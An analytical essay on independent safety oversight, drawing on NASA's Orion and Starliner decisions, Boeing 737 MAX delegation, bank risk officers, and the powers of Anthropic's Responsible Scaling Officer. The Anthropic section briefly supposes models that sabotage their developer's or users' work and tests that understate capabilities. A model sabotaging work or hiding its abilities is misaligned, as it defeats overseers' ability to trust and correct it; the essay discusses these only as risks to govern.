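Orion is the capsule NASA built to take astronauts to the Moon. Its heat shield should char and wear away gradually during re-entry, but chunks of it fell out on the capsule's first trip to the Moon, the uncrewed Artemis I mission of 2022. The public did not learn how bad the damage was until NASA's Inspector General published close-up pictures nearly a year and a half later.

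Engineers took more than a year to find an explanation. The shield's material, Avcoat, gives off gas when heated, and in places it was not porous enough to let the gas out, so pressure built up until the material cracked. According to Spaceflight Now's *NASA confident Artemis 2 heat shield will protect crew during re-entry*, the engineers who built the Apollo capsules had known about this and designed their heat shields accordingly, but a slight change to the recipe for Orion affected how well gas could pass through.

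The capsule for Artemis II, the first Orion flight with a crew, already had its heat shield attached, and that shield was even less permeable than the one on Artemis I. National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* explains that NASA made it that way so that technicians could more easily test the bonds between the shield and the capsule. The lower permeability made a different danger worse.

NASA could replace the shield, which would add a long delay to a programme already behind schedule, or fly it as it was. In December 2024 the agency decided to fly the existing shield on a different re-entry path. The new path would keep the heating high for longer, which engineers expected to keep the material permeable, but it would leave the capsule less room to steer away from bad weather at the splashdown site.

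The best-known objections came from outside the chain of technical authority. In April 2024, NASA appointed an independent team to check its work, and two members at first opposed flying Orion's heat shield. The chair, Paul Hill, also had doubts. He told the Planetary Society, for *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?*, that he had expected to tell NASA's engineers their idea would never work, but "happily was surprised they had a better story". The team argued over the report "sentence by sentence", Hill said in *After critics decry Orion heat shield decision, NASA reviewer says agency is correct*, and in the end all its members agreed on every conclusion.

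The two sceptics may have changed their minds because they saw good evidence, as should happen in a review, or they may have given in because everyone was tired and they were holding up the report. NASA published the report with heavy redactions, so outsiders cannot easily check what the two members objected to or how the others answered them. According to Hill, the depth of NASA's testing and the openness of its engineers persuaded the team. That is to the engineers' credit, but it also means that the reviewers depended on work by the people they were reviewing. Diane Vaughan saw the same limit in the shuttle's safety reviews.

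Some people who agreed with the plan still had reservations about the shield. Danny Olivas, a former astronaut who served on the team, called it "a deviant heat shield" that NASA would not want to give its astronauts, though he believed the agency understood the problem. CNN reported that even people who considered the mission safe acknowledged that some of the risk was unknown.

Some critics were not persuaded. *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, apparently by Charles Camarda, who flew on the first shuttle mission after the Columbia accident, describes a meeting where they put their case to Isaacman. Camarda rejected NASA's description of its analysis as conservative, a word he associated with both shuttle accidents. He also complained that the only person who offered to build a full physical model of the shield was a retired researcher he had brought to the meeting. The researcher admitted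 that even that model could not predict when pieces would break off.

Camarda was not sure that the NESC, the review team or the project's own investigators had understood his argument. If he is right, the NESC's separate budget was little help here. An independent office can still share a project's methods, and then it is likely to share its blind spots.

Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 and brought its four astronauts home from a trip around the Moon, so the shield has survived the new path once. The shield's condition is a better test of the decision than the crew's survival, because NASA had made a prediction about cracking. If the material stayed largely whole, the engineers' explanation looks much stronger. If it cracked again, the crew survived partly by luck, as shuttle crews did in the years before the Columbia accident.

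### Starliner: how to bring two astronauts home

In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule carried its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the space station. Several thrusters failed during the approach, and for a time the capsule could not manoeuvre properly. It docked, and NASA and Boeing spent much of the summer arguing about whether the two astronauts should return to Earth in it.

They had no agreed explanation for the thruster failures, so they could not be confident that the thrusters would work on the way down. In August NASA decided to bring Starliner back empty. It landed safely, and Wilmore and Williams returned months later in a SpaceX capsule. As with Discovery in 2006, the safe landing is weak evidence that the risk was low, since a capsule with a serious chance of failure would still usually land safely. The case for caution rests on how little anyone knew about the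 failures, and NASA still had not found the root cause in February 2026, according to Central Florida Public Media (2026).

The outcome appeared to be a success for the people who wanted to be careful. Steve Stich, who managed NASA's Commercial Crew Program, later said the decision had been unanimous. The Space Review quoted him describing "a tense technical discussion" and not a "yelling screaming kind of meeting".

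The later investigation report, which NASA released on 19 February 2026, describes more hostile disagreements than Stich did. Roulette, reporting for Reuters, quoted several unnamed officials whom the investigators had interviewed. One recalled "yelling in meetings", and another called it "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in". A third said there was no clear path for resolving conflict between the teams. Stich may have been talking about the final meetings, whereas many of the complaints concerned the early part of the mission, so the accounts do not flatly contradict each other.

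The complaint about resolving conflict is surprising, because by 2024 NASA had a formal dissent procedure that led up to the Administrator. Part of the explanation may be that formal dissent is a way to challenge a decision, and for weeks there was no decision. Russ DeLoach, NASA's safety chief, recalled a meeting where there was nothing yet to dissent from, because people were still discussing whether they had enough data to decide, and most thought they needed more. Boeing's part in the dispute may also have mattered, because the company owned the capsule's design and a procedure for settling arguments inside NASA does not obviously settle one with a contractor.

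A count of formal dissents would therefore have missed much of the trouble on Starliner. Investigators found it by interviewing people, which NASA does after something has gone badly wrong. It is hard to know how many missions that went better had similar trouble.

The 312-page report has many redactions in the sections on the technical causes. According to NASA, the investigators blamed hardware failures, gaps in testing, mistakes by leaders and a breakdown in culture. They described leaders at both the Commercial Crew Program and Boeing as "overly risk-tolerant" and found that trust between the two organisations had eroded. Isaacman added that more than 30 launch attempts had left people with "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue". Wattles noted in *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a 'Type A mishap' in new report* that the findings also covered weaknesses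 in NASA's model for overseeing Boeing.

Isaacman went further in a letter he read to reporters. He blamed decision-making and leadership as well as hardware, and warned that such failures could weaken NASA's safety culture (NASASpaceflight, 2026). "Programmatic advocacy exceeded reasonable bounds," he wrote, and he promised "leadership accountability" (The Space Review). In other words, people whose job was to make Starliner succeed had too much influence over whether it was safe. Isaacman did not run NASA in 2024, which made it easier for him to be blunt. But his diagnosis is close to the Columbia board's in 2003, and by 2024 NASA had had technical authorities for about two decades.

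### Who owned the risk

NASA's rules call for it to declare a mishap after events such as an injury or the destruction of property, and it can also declare a "high visibility close call". It did neither while Starliner was at the station, and the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel traced much of the confusion to the lack of a declaration.

A declaration would have given NASA's safety office responsibility for the investigation. Without one, "risk ownership and the decision-making authority were unclear" for a long period, according to panel member Charlie Precourt in *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*. The panel also found that the staff were under great stress, and that many believed their only task was to find a way to bring the crew home on Starliner.

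That belief reverses the burden of proof, much as Columbia's managers had done. A team looking for a way to use the capsule will tend to treat each doubt as an obstacle to clear, while a team investigating a mishap starts from the fact that something failed. Even with the same engineers and data, the second team would probably hear more about what worried the engineers.

NASA classified the Starliner flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, when it released the report in February 2026, about 20 months after the thrusters failed. The losses of Challenger and Columbia are in the same category (*NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*, Astronomy, 2026). NASA cited the financial damage and the loss of manoeuvrability near the station, which it had known about since the day it happened.

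The Columbia board had wanted NASA's technical authorities to decide what counts as an anomaly, but NASA had not given them that power. Whoever makes that decision also controls who investigates the anomaly. On Starliner, the technical authorities could object to a plan for bringing the crew home once someone proposed one. Until then, the programme that had spent years trying to get the capsule to fly was still working out what was wrong with it.

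## When does a separate safety line fail?

A separate safety line usually fails while it still formally exists. Its staff stop hearing about problems, good engineers stop wanting to join it, or managers learn that they can ignore it with few consequences. It can also make everyone else less careful, because they assume that safety is somebody else's job. These failures are hard to see from outside because the office may still have its charter, budget and place on the organisation chart.

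### The office sees only what the programme sends it

A technical authority can refuse a waiver only after somebody asks for one. If a project's engineers notice an odd vibration and their manager decides it is within normal limits, nobody has missed a requirement, so nobody requests a waiver and the authority has no occasion to use its powers.

After the Columbia accident, congressional staff asked David Woods, a researcher at Ohio State University who had advised the accident board, how to design an effective safety organisation. In *How to design a safety organization*, Woods (2012) answered that it has to be independent, involved in everyday decisions, informed about how people actually work, and informative, meaning that it should use what it learns to direct managers to weak spots. He admits that these requirements conflict. Managers can easily leave a safety office out of their meetings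 if it is distant enough to question their assumptions.

A separate safety line usually loses influence through what Woods calls the problem of "cold water and an empty gun". The safety staff raise a doubt that slows the work, which is the cold water. The managers then ask how to fix the problem without missing their deadline, and the safety staff have nothing to offer, which is the empty gun. After a few such meetings the managers stop inviting them, and the safety staff spend their time "tabulating irrelevant counts". Reporting to the top of the organisation can make this worse, because the people at the top are far from the work.

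The best remedy is to give the office enough money and expertise to be useful. Woods wants it to pay for improvements itself, such as new training when it finds that people respond badly to anomalies. NASA's Engineering and Safety Center earned invitations to programmes' meetings in much the same way. But programmes can stop inviting the office, so it also needs some information that no manager can withhold. Naval Reactors gets this by requiring a report of every departure from normal operation, however small.

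### Managers leave safety to the safety office

Once a safety office exists, a manager can take its signature as proof that a decision is safe. NASA's plan for its first technical authority did not make clear who would do much of the safety engineering that the field centres' safety offices had been doing. One likely result was that nobody would do it. Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who studied the plan, describes the confusion in *Engineering a Safer World*.

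Sidney Dekker, a writer on accidents, once flew for an airline whose safety department consisted of one person. In *Creating an Effective Safety Department* he sees some merit in this, because nobody there can believe that safety is the department's problem and everyone else can concentrate on operations. But he also thinks such an airline may know too little about its own dangers and respond badly to incidents.

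Banks offer some evidence that a separate safety line can make other managers less careful. Around 2000, regulators began trying to control how much risk banks took, and many banks appointed a chief risk officer, an executive responsible for risk across the whole bank. These banks' holdings of new and complex derivatives then rose sharply. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) suggests that the appointments helped to cause this. One reason is moral licensing, in which people who have done something virtuous feel freer to misbehave afterwards. Pernell told the University of Toronto that the new post probably led other managers to think someone was already handling risk, so they had less reason to police themselves.

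The study's other explanation is that many risk officers had built their careers on promising higher profits for a given amount of risk, and derivatives suited that purpose. If this is right, the people the banks hired to control risk had a reason to promote derivatives. The evidence is suggestive at best, because large derivatives holdings are only a rough sign of danger (banks also use them to reduce risk), and it is hard to know what thousands of managers were thinking.

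The usual remedy is to keep the project manager responsible for safety, as NASA does, and to make the project prove its case while the authority only judges it. This works better if the manager's career depends on the outcome, because a manager who will have changed jobs before anything breaks risks little by accepting responsibility.

### How an authority loses its standing

NASA had just started its first technical authority when it asked a group at MIT, including Leveson, to help assess it. *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) describes how the group looked for ways the authority might fail. The Chief Engineer's office, which ran the programme, partly funded the group.

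They analysed the organisation much as an engineer would analyse a machine. They began with the hazard, poor decisions by engineers and managers that lead to an accident. They then listed what would prevent such decisions, such as having qualified experts make the decisions and giving engineers a way to express doubts, and checked who at NASA was responsible for each safeguard. No one was responsible for some of them. For instance, engineers were to take their concerns to the warrant holders but had no defined way to raise a concern about a warrant holder.

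For each duty, the group then asked how the person responsible could get it wrong. A warrant holder could approve something unsafe, refuse something safe, take too long, or make a good decision that had no effect on the hardware. The group listed about 250 risks. NASA's experts, working separately, had found about 100, all of which were on MIT's list. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson cautions that a small part of the difference came from including more institutions, such as Congress and the White House. NASA may also have thought of some of the other risks and discarded them.

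The group built a computer simulation of the shuttle programme from nine linked models to find out which of these risks could reinforce one another. These included models of the technical authority, the shuttle's age, the launch rate, the skill and number of safety staff, the handling of incidents, and how successful the programme seemed to managers. A change in one model altered the others. For example, a run of successful launches raised managers' expectations, which increased the pressure to launch and drew money away from safety.

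They ran the simulation 200 times, with each run covering about 1,000 months. For each run, they randomly varied the authority's starting conditions within 30 percent of their best estimates.

The authority succeeded in more than three-quarters of the runs. Its effectiveness rose quickly and stayed high for a long time, keeping risk low. Even in these runs, its effectiveness slowly declined because people began to regard safety as a solved problem and moved resources to more urgent work. In one typical run, a serious accident or incident happened around month 850, about 70 years after the start, when the shuttle and its facilities had grown old.

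In the other runs the authority collapsed. It started well, but some combination of too little money, too few staff and too little support kept it from having a lasting effect. Its analyses got worse, so people respected it less, so it attracted weaker engineers, and its analyses got worse again. Accidents followed, and managers then put more money into safety, but by then the authority had lost too much credibility to make much use of the money. Its overwhelmed staff began issuing large numbers of waivers to keep the shuttle flying, which was roughly what NASA had created the authority to prevent.

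The three-quarters figure describes the simulation and does not estimate NASA's chance of success. With lower starting estimates, more of the runs would presumably have collapsed. The researchers had also built the vicious circle into the model, so its appearance in the results is not surprising. More interestingly, fairly modest differences at the start separated the authorities that lasted for decades from those that collapsed, and money spent after an accident could come too late. NASA soon replaced the warrants with a different system, so there was little time to check these results against events.

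An earlier version of the simulation had a similar threshold for contractors. Giving them more of the work made little difference to risk until NASA could no longer oversee them and integrate their work. Risk then rose steeply. The simulation cannot show how close NASA has come to that threshold since its 2025 staff cuts.

### Which warning signs come early

In the simulation, waivers accumulated only once risk was already rising fast. An organisation that tracks the number of waivers to judge an authority's health, a measure the Columbia board emphasised, may therefore learn of the problem too late to do much about it.

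Dulac and colleagues found that the number of incidents under investigation gave an earlier warning. At first the authority's staff can handle a growing backlog by working faster. Then they cut corners, so their remedies do less to prevent the next incident, and the backlog grows again. Eventually they cannot attend to every case in time. Because the backlog can also look small when people have stopped reporting problems, the group suggested checking it against NASA's separate database of problem reports.

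The group thought the most promising sign was whether the authority could keep recruiting the best engineers. People inside an organisation know which jobs carry prestige and will notice that an office is losing influence well before its head admits it. NASA could track who applied, who left and how good the warrant holders were. This seems like common sense to me, though the group had no data from real offices to confirm it.

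Able engineers have good reason to avoid the safety office if refusing approval damages their careers and the interesting work is elsewhere. The remedy is to make working there a route to senior posts, as Naval Reactors does for many of its field office leaders.

The group also noticed a conflict of interest in NASA's plan. The warrant holders, who made the decisions, had separate budgets and managers, but they relied for facts on "trusted agents", engineers who did tasks for them while also working on the project. These engineers were not independent. An overworked trusted agent might also become less alert to problems, even without wanting to hide them.

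A long run of successes is the hardest of these problems to fix, because an office that prevents accidents also removes the evidence that it is needed. Leveson's group concluded from its first, simpler model that an organisation should examine safety most carefully when a programme seems to be going very well. The Navy did something like this in 1984, when it ordered a review of SUBSAFE after two decades without losing a certified submarine. Few managers would pay for such a review when money is short and nothing has gone wrong.

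### The person at the top overrules it

Overruling a safety objection once, as Michael Griffin did when he decided to launch Discovery in 2006, may do little harm and may even be correct. The greater danger is that engineers who see a strong objection fail may not raise the next one, so the head of the organisation hears fewer objections and concludes that there is less to worry about.

Taking away the power to overrule would create other problems. The MIT group's list of four kinds of error includes refusing something safe and taking too long. An office that keeps making these errors will often lose support, and engineers will start to work around it. If nobody could reverse its refusals, it would also have little reason to be careful about them.

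A better protection is to ensure that overruling the safety line has consequences for the person who does it. An organisation can require that person to give written reasons and send them to people who do not work for its head, such as a board or a regulator. This helps only if those people are willing to act, and the Boeing 737 MAX case shows that even a regulator may not be.

### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

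Two 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation in the United States, had certified the aircraft as safe without doing all the checking itself. Good Morning America explained that the FAA delegates some certification work to manufacturers under a programme that Congress requires.

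At Boeing, this work went to "authorized representatives", Boeing employees who checked on the FAA's behalf that the aircraft's systems and designs met the agency's requirements. According to AirInsight, a House of Representatives committee that investigated the crashes found that this arrangement "creates inherent conflicts of interest", and that some representatives had failed to tell the FAA things that could have made the aircraft safer.

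In 2016, one of the representatives formally responsible for monitoring Boeing on the FAA's behalf raised concerns inside the company. Business Jet Traveler reported that the concerns never reached the FAA and did not lead to adequate design changes.

The representatives also worked under pressure. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* covers a survey on undue pressure taken in 2016, two years before the first crash. According to Claims Journal (2020), the FAA sent Boeing two letters of investigation about possible undue pressure on these staff, but only in June 2019 and March 2020, after both crashes.

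A Senate Commerce Committee report on whistleblowers gives an example of the conflict. An engineer named Kucera had to test General Electric engines on the FAA's behalf while also preparing the same engines to pass. He said this "would cross a line that should not be crossed". It is hard to see how anyone, however honest, could do both jobs well.

The FAA's own engineers did not have this conflict, and some of them objected. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) reported the committee's finding that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". The arrangement failed both because Boeing's representatives lacked independence from the company and because the FAA's experts, who had that independence, worked for managers who sided with Boeing.

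A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve new representatives at large aircraft makers and allows penalties for supervisors who interfere with them. These changes help protect the post, but the manufacturer still employs and pays the representatives. After the law passed, the Senate committee reported that the FAA was investigating continued undue pressure at Boeing.

A reasonable argument for delegation is that Boeing's engineers know the aircraft far better than a government office could, but the FAA benefited from their knowledge only when they shared it. A representative in the same position with the same expertise would have had less to lose by sharing it if the FAA had decided their pay and promotion.

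### What happened at the banks

Spacecraft and airliner accidents are too rare to test statistically whether it matters whom a safety office reports to. Banks are a better subject because there are many of them, they publish a good deal about their management, and they all faced the same crisis in 2007 and 2008.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, asked whether it mattered who the chief risk officer reported to. They collected data on 372 American banks, whose shares lost an average of 38 percent between July 2007 and December 2008. Only 85 of the banks, mostly larger ones, published enough information to show who the risk officer reported to. At seven of these the risk officer reported directly to the board, and at six to the chief executive.

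After allowing for size, capital and other characteristics, the researchers found that share returns were 24 to 33 percentage points higher at the seven banks, and 28 to 37 points lower at the six banks where the risk officer reported to the chief executive, than at banks in neither group. Giving the risk officer a seat among the bank's top executives made no clear difference.

This result depends on only 13 banks, so it supports a reporting line that bypasses people with targets to meet less strongly than it appears to. If two or three of the seven had done well for some other reason, much of the effect could disappear. Confounding is also a serious problem, because a board that wants to hear directly from its risk officer is probably cautious, and a cautious board would have kept the bank out of trouble in other ways. Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no valid way to separate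 the two explanations statistically.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, had more data but asked a different question. They followed 72 large bank holding companies, which owned 78 percent of the assets in the American banking system, from 1995 to 2010. For each they calculated an index of how strong its risk management was. The index combined six things:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
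- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average.

The reporting line was not part of the index, so the study is evidence about the officer's standing and the board's attention.

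The main measure of danger was "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's shares on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7 percent. A bank whose index was one standard deviation higher (a fairly typical difference between banks) had tail risk 5.4 to 13.2 percent lower the following year, so its shares fell by about 4.1 to 4.4 percent on its worst days instead of 4.7. The benefit is modest, and more believable than a gap of 30 points.

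The larger figure comes from comparing each bank with itself over time, which controls for lasting differences in culture between banks but not for changes in a bank's willingness to take risks. After a frightening year, a bank might promote its risk officer and sell its riskiest assets, and the promotion would then seem to have made it safer. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests and concluded that such changes could not explain the whole effect, though they also wrote that the two explanations are very hard to tell apart.

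They also found, discouragingly for reformers, that banks that had suffered the worst days in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management than other banks in the following years and did not strengthen it any faster. One bad experience apparently did not change how these banks did business.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made it possible to test whether requiring a strong risk function makes banks safer. It required banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer who reported to both the chief executive and that committee. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) studied 94 banks. It compared banks that the law had forced to change with banks that already complied, and then banks just above each asset threshold with banks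 just below it.

Neither requirement reduced risk. There was weak evidence that the new risk officers increased it, which would fit the moral licensing that Dobbin and his colleagues suspected. Of the three studies, this one is best designed to show cause and effect, because the law, rather than the banks' own caution, determined which banks had to change. But its findings apply only to banks near the size limits, and the researchers could not tell from public records whether the new officers reported to the committee as the law required.

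The three studies conflict less than they first appear to. Banks that give their risk officer rank, pay and access to the board seem to do somewhat better than banks that create the post because they have to, though the cause may be either the officer or the attitude that led to the appointment. For a technical authority, this suggests that the title achieves little without powers and standing, and that an organisation that resents the office can probably make it useless while obeying every rule.

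### Separate the safety staff or put them with the designers?

The strongest argument for putting safety staff with the designers is that most of the decisions that make a machine safe or dangerous come early, when an engineer chooses a material or decides where to run a pipe. A safety specialist at the next desk can suggest a different route before anyone draws the pipe. A separate authority may first see it a year later, in a request for a waiver, when moving it would cost millions and delay the launch. Leveson helped NASA look for flaws in its separate authority, but thought hazard analysis belonged in engineering.

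Embedding also avoids much of the filtering, because the specialist hears about a problem from the person who found it. Some manufacturers embed their safety staff this way. At Rockwell Automation, which makes industrial equipment, each plant's safety staff report to the plant manager. According to Safety+Health's *Position of Influence*, this makes safety "an integrated decision point", while the company's central safety function reports to the legal department as a check on operations.

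The case for separation starts with disagreements between the specialist and the project. An embedded specialist who wants to delay a launch has to oppose close colleagues, and perhaps the manager who will write his next appraisal. After a year of sharing the designers' assumptions, he may also come to find their arguments convincing without noticing that he has changed his mind. Boeing's representatives were about as embedded as anyone could be, yet their concerns did not reach the regulator.

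Supporters of embedding safety staff can cite Naval Reactors, where safety staff and designers share a director who has little to gain from haste. The example is less reassuring for an organisation whose head has promised investors or a government to finish by a certain date. OpenAI's merger of its safety and research staff also raises the question of whether their shared leader would gain from haste.

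Banks' risk officers have divided over a similar choice. *Risk Management at Crunch Time* describes some who wanted to be influential expert advisers on important business decisions, and others who wanted to build risk into the formal system for measuring performance. Advisers hear more because people consult them willingly, but officers with formal control over how performance is measured are harder to ignore.

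Woods wants a safety organisation whose authority overlaps with that of the line managers and which is independent enough to argue with them, rather than one office that commands the others. He compares safety to a fishery, which each boat can deplete a little for its own profit until no fish are left. The political economist Elinor Ostrom found that communities often manage such resources well through several bodies with overlapping authority, and that a single commanding body tends to do badly. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because fishermen who empty a fishery lose their own living, whereas a manager who uses up a safety margin may have been promoted before the accident, which usually kills other people.

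Much of the dispute goes away if an organisation separates finding problems from refusing to proceed, which people tend to treat as one job. The people who look for problems need to be close to the work, so they should sit with the designers. Whoever can refuse to proceed should not answer to the project, because that decision requires distance from the schedule. The link between the two jobs is difficult to get right, and it was weak for both NASA's trusted agents and Boeing's representatives. The embedded engineers' pay and next job need to depend on the person who can refuse, and the project has to accept their presence.

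## What can Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer decide?

At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and the chief executive jointly approve assessments of catastrophic risk. They also decide together whether to go ahead with training or release plans that depend on those assessments. Read literally, the rules let the RSO stop a release by withholding approval. But the rules do not cover a disagreement between the two, and they give the RSO no fixed term, separate budget or protection from dismissal.

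The post exists under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, a voluntary policy on dangers such as AI-assisted biological weapons and AI systems that sabotage their developer's work. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic's web page about the policy still listed it as current when updated on 2 December.

### Six duties

The RSO is a member of staff responsible for carrying out the policy. Anthropic lists six duties and leaves room for others:

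- proposing changes to the policy
- approving "relevant" decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the risk assessments
- checking that major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, are consistent with the policy
- overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether it allocates enough resources
- receiving and dealing with reports that someone may have broken the policy
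- making judgement calls about what the policy means and how it applies.

Only the second duty lets the RSO delay a model. The third is more useful than it looks. A contract that promises a customer a new model by a certain date creates a deadline, and an RSO who reads the contract before anyone signs it can object while the date is still easy to change.

The sixth duty may matter as much as the second, because the policy's thresholds are descriptions, not test scores. One threshold, for AI that automates AI research, counts as met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress and the trend points to further acceleration. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined factor of 9, the doubled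 rate would be a factor of about 81. Nobody can measure that rate directly, so someone has to judge whether the company has reached it.

### From a draft to a decision

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers every model the company has released to the public, plus internal models that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. For each danger, the report describes what the models can do, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. It must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

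Anthropic's experts write the draft. Colleagues then criticise it, looking for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to criticise it too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists a review by Claude in its contents. The draft and the criticism go to the chief executive and the RSO, who make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans that depend on it.

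They must then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Passing on the criticism protects against filtered safety information because directors can read what a doubtful researcher wrote as well as a manager's summary of it, though they read it after the decision has been made.

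The board and the LTBT must approve a Risk Report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models would create most of it anyway. This argument may sometimes be correct, but any developer can make it at any time, so it makes sense to require consent from people outside management.

The rule's weakness is that someone must first decide that the marginal argument played a major part, and the policy does not give that job to anyone outside management. The rule has probably not yet applied, because Anthropic rated every risk as low or very low in both its 2026 reports, and it needs the argument only when it considers the industry's risk high.

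| Decision | Who makes it | Who else takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a Risk Report and the plans based on it | Chief executive and RSO | Board and LTBT, informed afterwards |
| Approving a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk | Board and LTBT, as well as the chief executive and RSO | |
| Changing the policy | Board | Chief executive and RSO propose; LTBT consulted |
| Choosing outside reviewers | Anthropic, with the LTBT's approval | Board consulted |
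| Interpreting the policy | RSO | |

The LTBT can refuse a reviewer, but Anthropic only has to consult it about changes to the RSP. At least under the RSP, the board could therefore remove the LTBT's right to approve Risk Reports even if the LTBT objected.

Anthropic can release models between Risk Reports. When it releases one that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis of that model. For a riskier internal model, it has 30 days after recognising the risk to publish the analysis. The four steps from draft to board apply only to the full reports, so between reports the main check is the RSO's general duty to approve decisions.

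### If the RSO refuses

Suppose the chief executive wants to release a model next month, but the RSO thinks the evidence that it won't sabotage its users is too weak. The policy requires both of them to make the decision, so the chief executive's approval is not enough. The chief executive also can't change that requirement alone, because the same two people must propose any change to the policy and the board must approve it.

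The written rules have no tie-break. They do not require anyone to tell the board that the RSO has refused, since the board hears about reports once the two have approved them. They also don't specify who appoints the RSO, who can remove them, or whom they report to. A company's board can normally settle a dispute between its executives, so it could presumably overrule the RSO, and it might not have to explain its decision to anyone.

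Anthropic may have internal rules that fill these gaps. If it does not, a chief executive who can replace the RSO could get around the veto by doing so. That would be risky, because at least 200 employees would have read the report and might ask why the RSO was replaced.

### Ways to go round the office

An employee who suspects a breach of the policy can report it by name or anonymously, and does not have to report it to the RSO. Anthropic must offer at least one other recipient who is an executive and does not work under the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, one of the possible recipients must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect the employee from retaliation, and update the board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not substantiate. It must promptly tell the board about any substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk.

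In March 2026 Anthropic published an expanded version of these arrangements that lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. This should help, because people who are unsure whether a rule applies tend to say nothing. The company has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

All of this applies only to breaches. A researcher who thinks a Risk Report followed every procedure but reached the wrong conclusion has no breach to report and has to rely on the internal criticism stage.

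The number of people who can criticise a full report has also fallen, though anyone writing a misleading one would still have to deceive many readers. Until July 2026, Anthropic shared unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Now it shares them with at least 200 employees, and everyone else with regular clearance gets a minimally redacted version. Anthropic says it made the change because some facts are important to the risk assessment but too sensitive for a growing company to circulate.

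Outside review is compulsory only if a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated research and its public version omits so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions. The RSO, the chief executive, the board or the LTBT can each declare that the public version omits too much. Since April 2026 the LTBT has also been able to demand a review at any time. The reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They get the report after the chief executive and the RSO have approved it, within a week of the board and the LTBT receiving it, and are asked to comment publicly within 30 days.

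About once a year, Anthropic is supposed to hire an outside party to check that it followed its main procedures. This check could show whether the Responsible Scaling Officer approved a report, but not whether the report deserved approval.

### Who has held the post

Both RSOs appointed under the policy's first two versions were Anthropic founders. Sam McCandlish, the chief technology officer, was the first, and Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, took over in October 2024. At that time, Anthropic was also recruiting someone to lead its work on responsible scaling. Anthropic does not name the RSO in the policy, so its list of changes would not record a new appointment.

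A chief science officer's main job is to help the company build better models. When he decides whether one of those models is safe enough, he is partly judging his own work, and refusing would delay research he wants to succeed. A founder also presumably owns a good deal of the company, which has been preparing to sell shares to the public. These conflicts could affect his judgment even if he acts in good faith. The reporting rules address a similar conflict, since without them a junior researcher who wants to complain about a shortcut in research might have to complain to the head of research.

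There is still a good case for a senior insider. Kaplan can follow the technical evidence without needing it simplified, and few people would dare to keep him out of a meeting. He can get staff and computing time for safety tests. A chief executive would find it much harder to dismiss a fellow founder than a compliance manager. The studies of banks also weakly support choosing a senior insider.

But seniority makes it possible to refuse without giving anyone a reason to. A founder who held only this job would keep most of his standing and have less of a conflict of interest, though he would still own his shares in the company.

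### The rule the first RSOs enforced

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), of September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level and the safeguards were not ready. That promise remained in place until early 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

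In October 2024 Anthropic looked back at its first year and disclosed four lapses:

- It had finished one set of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It had replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which the policy arguably required.
- Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, so they could have understated what it could do.
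- Tests in one area were not designed to show the safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and they do look minor. The third deserves more attention than the late tests, because a test that understates a model's abilities falsely reassures everyone who reads the result. In three of the four cases, Anthropic responded by changing or clarifying the rule, for example by extending the deadline from three months to six. Each change had a sensible reason (rushed tests are often poor tests), but an office that can help rewrite a requirement after it has been missed needs someone else to review the changes.

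The rule had its clearest effect in May 2025. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 crossed the threshold for helping people make chemical, biological or similar weapons, but it released the model with stronger protections, known as ASL-3, because it could not rule this out. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the protections against chemical and biological misuse include software that screens conversations as they happen, vetting of users who are exempt from the screening, rewards for outsiders who find ways round it, and controls against theft of the model.

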